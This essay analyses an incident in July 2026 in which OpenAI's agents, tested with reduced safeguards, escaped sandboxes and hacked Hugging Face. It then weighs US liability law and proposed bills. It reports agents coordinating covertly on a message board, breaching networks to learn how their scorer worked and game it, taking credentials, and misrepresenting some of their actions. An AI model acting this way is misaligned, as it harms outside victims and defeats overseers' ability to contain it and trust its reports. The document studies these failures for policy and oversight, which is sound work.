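In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a third party's network, though no one at OpenAI had told them to. The agents of the three imaginary deployers do the same. Congress had never written a liability rule for that situation, and within three months its members had announced two bills to create one.

### What happened in July

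OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to learn what the models could do. The agents worked in sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. An unreleased research model did most of the damage in the breach.

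Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. The agents kept working and found a way to leave messages in a shared internal system and reach the internet through it. From 11 July they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and they took credentials and a limited amount of private data.

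Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. The attack gained the agents nothing, because they already had a way to produce the answers and had wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they got them.

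Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July. By then, the agents had turned to OpenAI's own network. The staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

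The order of events supports part of the theory about monitoring. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but not which model was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm led to the model's identification. Without such an alarm, a developer and the victim might never learn that the developer's agents were responsible.

Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes another incident, a May attack that forced the software registry RubyGems to suspend new sign-ups. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. Agents also targeted an Australian government website that held health information. OpenAI says it has notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activity.

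### What OpenAI knew, and what it had switched off

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. In early July, heavy use by agents brought down the shared system. Security staff closed the holes they knew about and rebuilt the system, which erased the messages. Testing then resumed. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board, and by 8 July the agents had built another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the company's technical report that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

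OpenAI also had a control that it didn't use on this test. Its automated monitors read the reasoning that models write out as they work, and they covered many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

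A second estimate concerns safeguards on the models themselves. In later tests, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some conditions when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The July test was meant to measure what the models could do with fewer restraints, so using those safeguards would have partly defeated its purpose, but monitoring need not have interfered with it.

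This fits the earlier observation that companies' main decision about a control is how much of their work it covers. It doesn't show that fear of liability kept the monitors off, since computing cost and misplaced confidence in the sandbox are simpler explanations.

The account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone. The scope it agreed with Wijk and colleagues excluded its own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say nothing else important to their conclusions was removed without noting it in the report. Still, OpenAI had little reason to invent failures that make it look careless.

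### Why existing law fits poorly

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bans intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Victims who lose at least $5,000 can also sue under it. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September that having to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, because lawmakers wrote that standard for human offenders.

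Some of the agents' written reasoning does look like intent. One agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and others refused to take part because they considered it unethical. But a court that treated an agent's reasoning as its developer's intent would treat careless developers the same as malicious ones. Participants in an October discussion reported by Keith (2026) in *Panel* warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law.

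The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI anyway, under California's hacking and unfair competition laws. OpenAI has cited in its defence the technical report it published and its decision to slow development. The report could also help the plaintiff, because it documents the warnings that OpenAI missed.

Vicarious liability would be simpler for a victim, but it doesn't currently cover AI agents. Gabriel Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that OpenAI would have been liable if an employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise. Dickinson Wright notes that an influential summary of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it.

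This rule prevents a company from blaming its software. In 2024, Air Canada argued that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline to what the chatbot had told a customer. However, someone who causes an accident with an instrument normally pays only if they were careless, whereas vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer was careful.

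Lawmakers could extend vicarious liability, which requires a wrongful act, to AI agents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares two ways of deciding whether an agent has broken the law. One is to impose legal duties on the agent itself, and the other is to consider whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. A court could use either method to establish the wrongful act.

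The company's liability might then depend on why the agent did it. Weil gives the example of a nightclub, which is liable if a bouncer breaks a customer's arm while working the door too roughly, but not if he leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. On this reasoning OpenAI would probably be liable, since its agents were pursuing the test score it had told them to pursue.

The agents' transcripts make that less certain. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials for the group. If a court decided that these agents were acting outside their assigned work, OpenAI would not be liable for the agents it controlled least. A developer would also have a reason to argue that its agents had strayed as far as possible from their instructions.

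That leaves negligence, which requires a victim to prove that the company owed it a duty of care and caused the loss by failing to take reasonable precautions. Weil wrote in July that this could be hard to prove, because there is no agreed standard for containing an advanced model and the developer holds the evidence. He also thought it unclear whether OpenAI had been unreasonable to relax the models' safeguards, given what it knew and hoped to learn.

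The account OpenAI published in August makes a negligence claim easier. A victim could ask why OpenAI left its existing monitors off when it restarted the tests after agents had escaped, instead of having to prove how a good sandbox should work. A court might compare those monitors to the missing radio in the tugboat case. If the test used $5 million of computing and monitoring added 20%, the monitoring would have cost $1 million. That would be worth paying to remove a 10% chance of a $10 million break-in.

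Hugging Face showed no sign in July of wanting to sue. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection law, and wants a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without guardrails approved by a third party. Such an order would directly affect control infrastructure, regardless of any damages.

### Weil's case for strict liability and punitive damages

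Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, wants courts to treat the development of the most advanced AI models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. The developer would then be strictly liable for harm caused by what makes the activity abnormally dangerous. Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

The category exists for activities that remain dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Weil cites the July break-in as an example, since OpenAI had rules forbidding such conduct, had trained its models to follow them, and had isolated the test. The August account weakens the example, because some of the danger came from people's failure to act on warnings. But it doesn't undermine the more practical argument for strict liability, that victims would no longer have to prove what reasonable containment is.

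Strict liability would also cover decisions that a court would struggle to judge. OpenAI says that leaving so many apparently impossible tasks in its test and letting agents work on them for so long both contributed to the incident. A judge could understand that a monitor was switched off, but would find it much harder to say whether a careful developer would have made those two choices.

Having to compensate victims can't fully deter a developer from causing harm that it couldn't pay for. Weil therefore proposes compulsory insurance, starting when a developer first uses a model internally or even earlier, because the July test involved no released product. Under the proposal, courts would also add punitive damages in proportion to any risk the developer had imposed on others that was too large to insure.

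Suppose each escape by a developer's agents does $1 million of damage and has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing another $50 billion. Even with insurance, the developer could pay for only $10 billion of that. On average, each escape does $51 million of damage, but the developer would pay only $11 million. Punitive damages of $40 million after an ordinary escape would make up the difference.

If the yearly chance of an escape were 10%, a sandbox that halved it would be worth $550,000 a year to the developer without the punitive damages and about $2.55 million with them.

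The punitive damages depend on the one-in-1,000 risk, and nobody knows the true risk for a real model. If the court put it at one in 10,000, the damages would be $4 million, and at one in 100 they would be $400 million. Weil concedes that the risk in July may have been small, because the agents seemed to be trying only to succeed in the test. Awarding punitive damages against a careful developer would also be a big change for American courts.

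These damages would depend on how much the developer's other controls reduced the risk of catastrophe, regardless of its intent. If those controls made an escape ten times less likely to become a catastrophe, the developer's punitive damages would fall from $40 million to $4 million. It would need good records to convince a court that the controls had reduced the risk that much.

### Whether developers would hide small incidents

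Large penalties for small incidents also give developers a reason not to disclose them. In the example, an ordinary escape costs the developer $1 million under strict liability alone and $41 million with punitive damages. Suppose outsiders have a 30% chance of tracing the escape to the developer.

| Rule | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Gain from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability only | $1 million | $0.3 million | $0.7 million |
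| Strict liability and punitive damages | $41 million | $12.3 million | $28.7 million |

Courts could remove what a developer gains by staying silent if they cut the punitive damages by at least 72% for prompt reporting. This is the same solution as in the composite regime. Weil wants insurance and liability rules in place before the next major incident, and this discount would fit naturally with them.

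A developer takes a greater risk by staying silent when the victim has already called the police, as Hugging Face had. The temptation to stay silent is probably greatest after events like those OpenAI's staff saw in May. An escape that harms no outsider creates no claim for damages, but a written report of it could later prove that the developer knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability also applies here, because records that prove causation would still hurt the developer.

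Some evidence suggests that the wish to keep information flowing affects what gets published. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they were aware their investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Presumably they thought embarrassment, as well as lawsuits, might deter developers.

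Two witnesses at the September hearing suggested ways to make suppression harder. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, asked developers and the government to tell the public more about incidents and how well safeguards work. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, recommended requiring outside evaluations during development and requiring developers to preserve agents' written reasoning. If the law required those records, a developer could not lower its expected liability by never creating them.

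The records would need protection from the agents too, because logs help a court tell a careless company from a malicious one only if the agents can't rewrite them. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents succeeded in misrepresenting some of their own actions, though only on a small scale.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk, the bill sets separate tests for operators (called deployers above) and developers. It would apply the federal hacking law to an operator that knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general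 could also sue to stop hacking offences by operators or developers.

Hawley has talked mostly about recklessness, but the bill's test for developers is closer to negligence. A developer could therefore face prosecution for carelessness, which is unusual for a serious crime. Murphy said the bill would force the heads of large AI companies to develop AI responsibly or face prison.

The words "had reason to know" matter for testing because, if only actual knowledge counted, a developer could protect itself from liability by never checking whether its agents could hack. Hawley's earlier description, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, referred to companies that know their agents are capable of crime, which would leave that loophole open. OpenAI would meet either standard because it ran the July test to measure its models' hacking ability.

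Under the operator test, a court would presumably ask whether the people running the agent were reckless, since an agent can't be reckless in the legal sense. At OpenAI, one team had seen the message board, but the leaders who handled the July outage, and who most needed the information, had not heard of it. The court in the BP case counted a single employee's gross negligence against the company. If courts applying this bill looked only at what senior staff knew, companies would have a reason to keep bad news from those staff.

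The developer test gives companies more reason to monitor than strict liability would. In the earlier example, a company expected to pay 6 a year without monitoring and 13.8 with it. Suppose the company now avoids the penalty if a court accepts monitoring as a reasonable safeguard. It would then pay only the 3 that the monitoring system costs. Monitoring is worthwhile as long as courts accept it more than about 72% of the time.

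Strict liability has the advantage once a developer has met the bill's test, because the bill, like Ohio's defence, would then give it no reason to do more. Reporting an incident doesn't help a developer meet either test, so one that discovered a break-in by its own agents would still have to weigh the damage a report might do to its defence.

### Trahan's bill and the others before Congress

On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when agents cause harm. Hugging Face would count as a third party because it was not using OpenAI's agents. The draft addresses a gap in New Jersey's chatbot bill, which protects only users.

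The CLAIM Act's effect on spending on controls depends on what a victim would still have to prove. If the act made suing easier but kept the fault requirement, careful developers would have more reason to keep logs. If it removed that requirement, it would work like strict liability, and a company's logs would mostly help the victim.

Neither bill had become law by late November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed both on 18 November among the proposals that the incoming Congress might consider. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both houses in the new Congress, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI.

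Two older proposals use product liability law. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* says the act would make developers liable for defective designs and missing warnings, among other things. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified a system without permission or deliberately misused it. Otherwise, it could ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer was available and solvent. That condition would help victims get paid, but a deployer that expected an early dismissal would have less reason to restrict its agent's permissions.

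Senator Marsha Blackburn released a much longer draft in March 2026. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), the draft would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. If both contributed to the harm, the victim could recover the full amount from either. Each would then have a reason to check the other's controls, especially if the other had little money.

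Other bills would require controls directly. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in June, would make developers report incidents and undergo independent audits. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was rewriting it to require more incident reporting. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems, and the Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for using agents securely. These duties would apply even if a company couldn't pay damages or nobody could trace the harm it caused.

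Anthropic has circulated a bill of its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would require developers of the most powerful models to test them, submit to independent evaluation and maintain a strong security programme. With a judge's approval, the government could block a model that created an immediate danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The July break-in would almost certainly have fallen below those thresholds.

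The AI AGENT Act has little to do with the break-in, though the two are often associated. The bill mainly concerns the right of verified agents to use large online platforms on behalf of consumers. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on the day OpenAI announced its role in the break-in, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that he cited the incident.

The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September it announced that AI executives had signed a document calling for "layers of controls and audits". Trump called the document "morally binding", and Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound. Breaking the commitment might lose a company some goodwill in Washington, but it wouldn't increase what the company owed a victim.

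### Contracts that make the customer responsible

As Congress considers increasing AI developers' liability, at least one large provider has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright. Such a clause mainly affects how the provider and the customer divide the loss. It doesn't bind a third party whose network the agent damages, because the third party never agreed to it.

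Suppose a customer tells an agent to stay inside the customer's own network, but the agent ignores the instruction and does $10 million of damage to a third party. If the customer has to pay for all the damage, it has a strong reason to limit the agent's permissions and monitor what it does. The provider has less reason to fix the model, although it might lose customers if the problem continued. A small customer might have only $1 million, so the third party would recover little unless it could also sue the provider.

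The AI LEAD Act and Blackburn's draft would both make some contract terms unenforceable if they waive people's rights or unreasonably limit liability. But the bills might not stop two businesses from agreeing on which of them pays a stranger's claim. A court could reasonably treat such an agreement as allocating risk, like an insurance policy, rather than limiting what the stranger can recover.

These terms had no bearing on the July break-in because OpenAI was running its own agents and had no customer to hold responsible. The incident is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when a deployer's agent, built on another company's model, commits a similar break-in.

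### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed afterwards

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the models in the July test. For Astra-class models, the requirement also covers ordinary use with tools. The company is building more isolated sandboxes and has added network barriers, so that breaching one barrier should no longer be enough to reach the internet. It also uses its own models to attack those barriers continuously.

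OpenAI says it is also making organisational changes by writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. These rules address the July failure more directly than a stronger sandbox does, because staff had seen the earlier escape but the warning had not reached the people in charge. Separately, OpenAI began training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible, which is alignment work.

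OpenAI made this large investment in control infrastructure while facing no new liability rule. Hugging Face had not sued, and OpenAI announced the changes in August, before the Hawley–Murphy bill and the CLAIM Act were announced. OpenAI may still have expected lawsuits and new laws, and acted partly to improve its position.

OpenAI had other strong motives. The agents had gained full administrator access to one of its own research clusters, so better containment would protect the company even if it never had to compensate anyone. OpenAI also said it was preparing for Astra's hacking abilities separately from its response to the incident. Customers are also unlikely to trust agents that OpenAI can't contain.

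Anthropic's changes are also hard to attribute to liability, because its security drive began before it disclosed any breach. Public embarrassment and fear of what the next models might do could explain most of both companies' changes.

The July break-in shows that a developer can invest heavily after a failure even without a graded penalty. It is much weaker evidence of why OpenAI had left the test unmonitored beforehand, when the cost of monitoring was certain and an incident was only possible. A liability rule would have to change decisions like that earlier one.

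### The effect on the three deployers

In the table's hypothetical cases, each deployer built its own agent, as OpenAI did, so rules for developers also apply to the deployer. Each agent has done $10 million of damage to a third party's network.

| Rule | Careful, controls fail | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | Probably nothing | $10 million if the victim proves negligence | $10 million, probably with punitive damages and prosecution |
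| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million, probably with punitive damages and prosecution |
| Weil's punitive damages added to strict liability | $10 million plus a smaller sum for the risk it imposed | $10 million plus a larger sum | At least as much as the careless deployer, and prosecution |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Nothing under the bill if its safeguards were reasonable | Damages, and possible prosecution, if it had reason to know the agent could hack | Damages and prosecution |
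| CLAIM Act, if victims must still prove fault | Probably nothing | $10 million, with an easier lawsuit for the victim | $10 million or more, with an easier lawsuit |
| CLAIM Act, if they need not | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million or more |

If the three deployers had bought the agent from another company, the careful one would fare better under several of these rules. Weil proposes strict liability for developers, and he supports bills in Rhode Island and New York that would make the developer pay when neither the user nor anyone who adapted the model was at fault. The careless deployer, which skipped its controls to save money, would benefit from the Hawley–Murphy bill's higher threshold for operators. A prosecutor would have to show that it ran the agent recklessly, and if it had never looked into the risk, it might argue that it was only negligent.

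The malicious deployer would gain little from these distinctions. It wanted the break-in, so existing hacking law covers it, provided investigators can find out who deployed the agent and what the deployer's staff told the agent to do.
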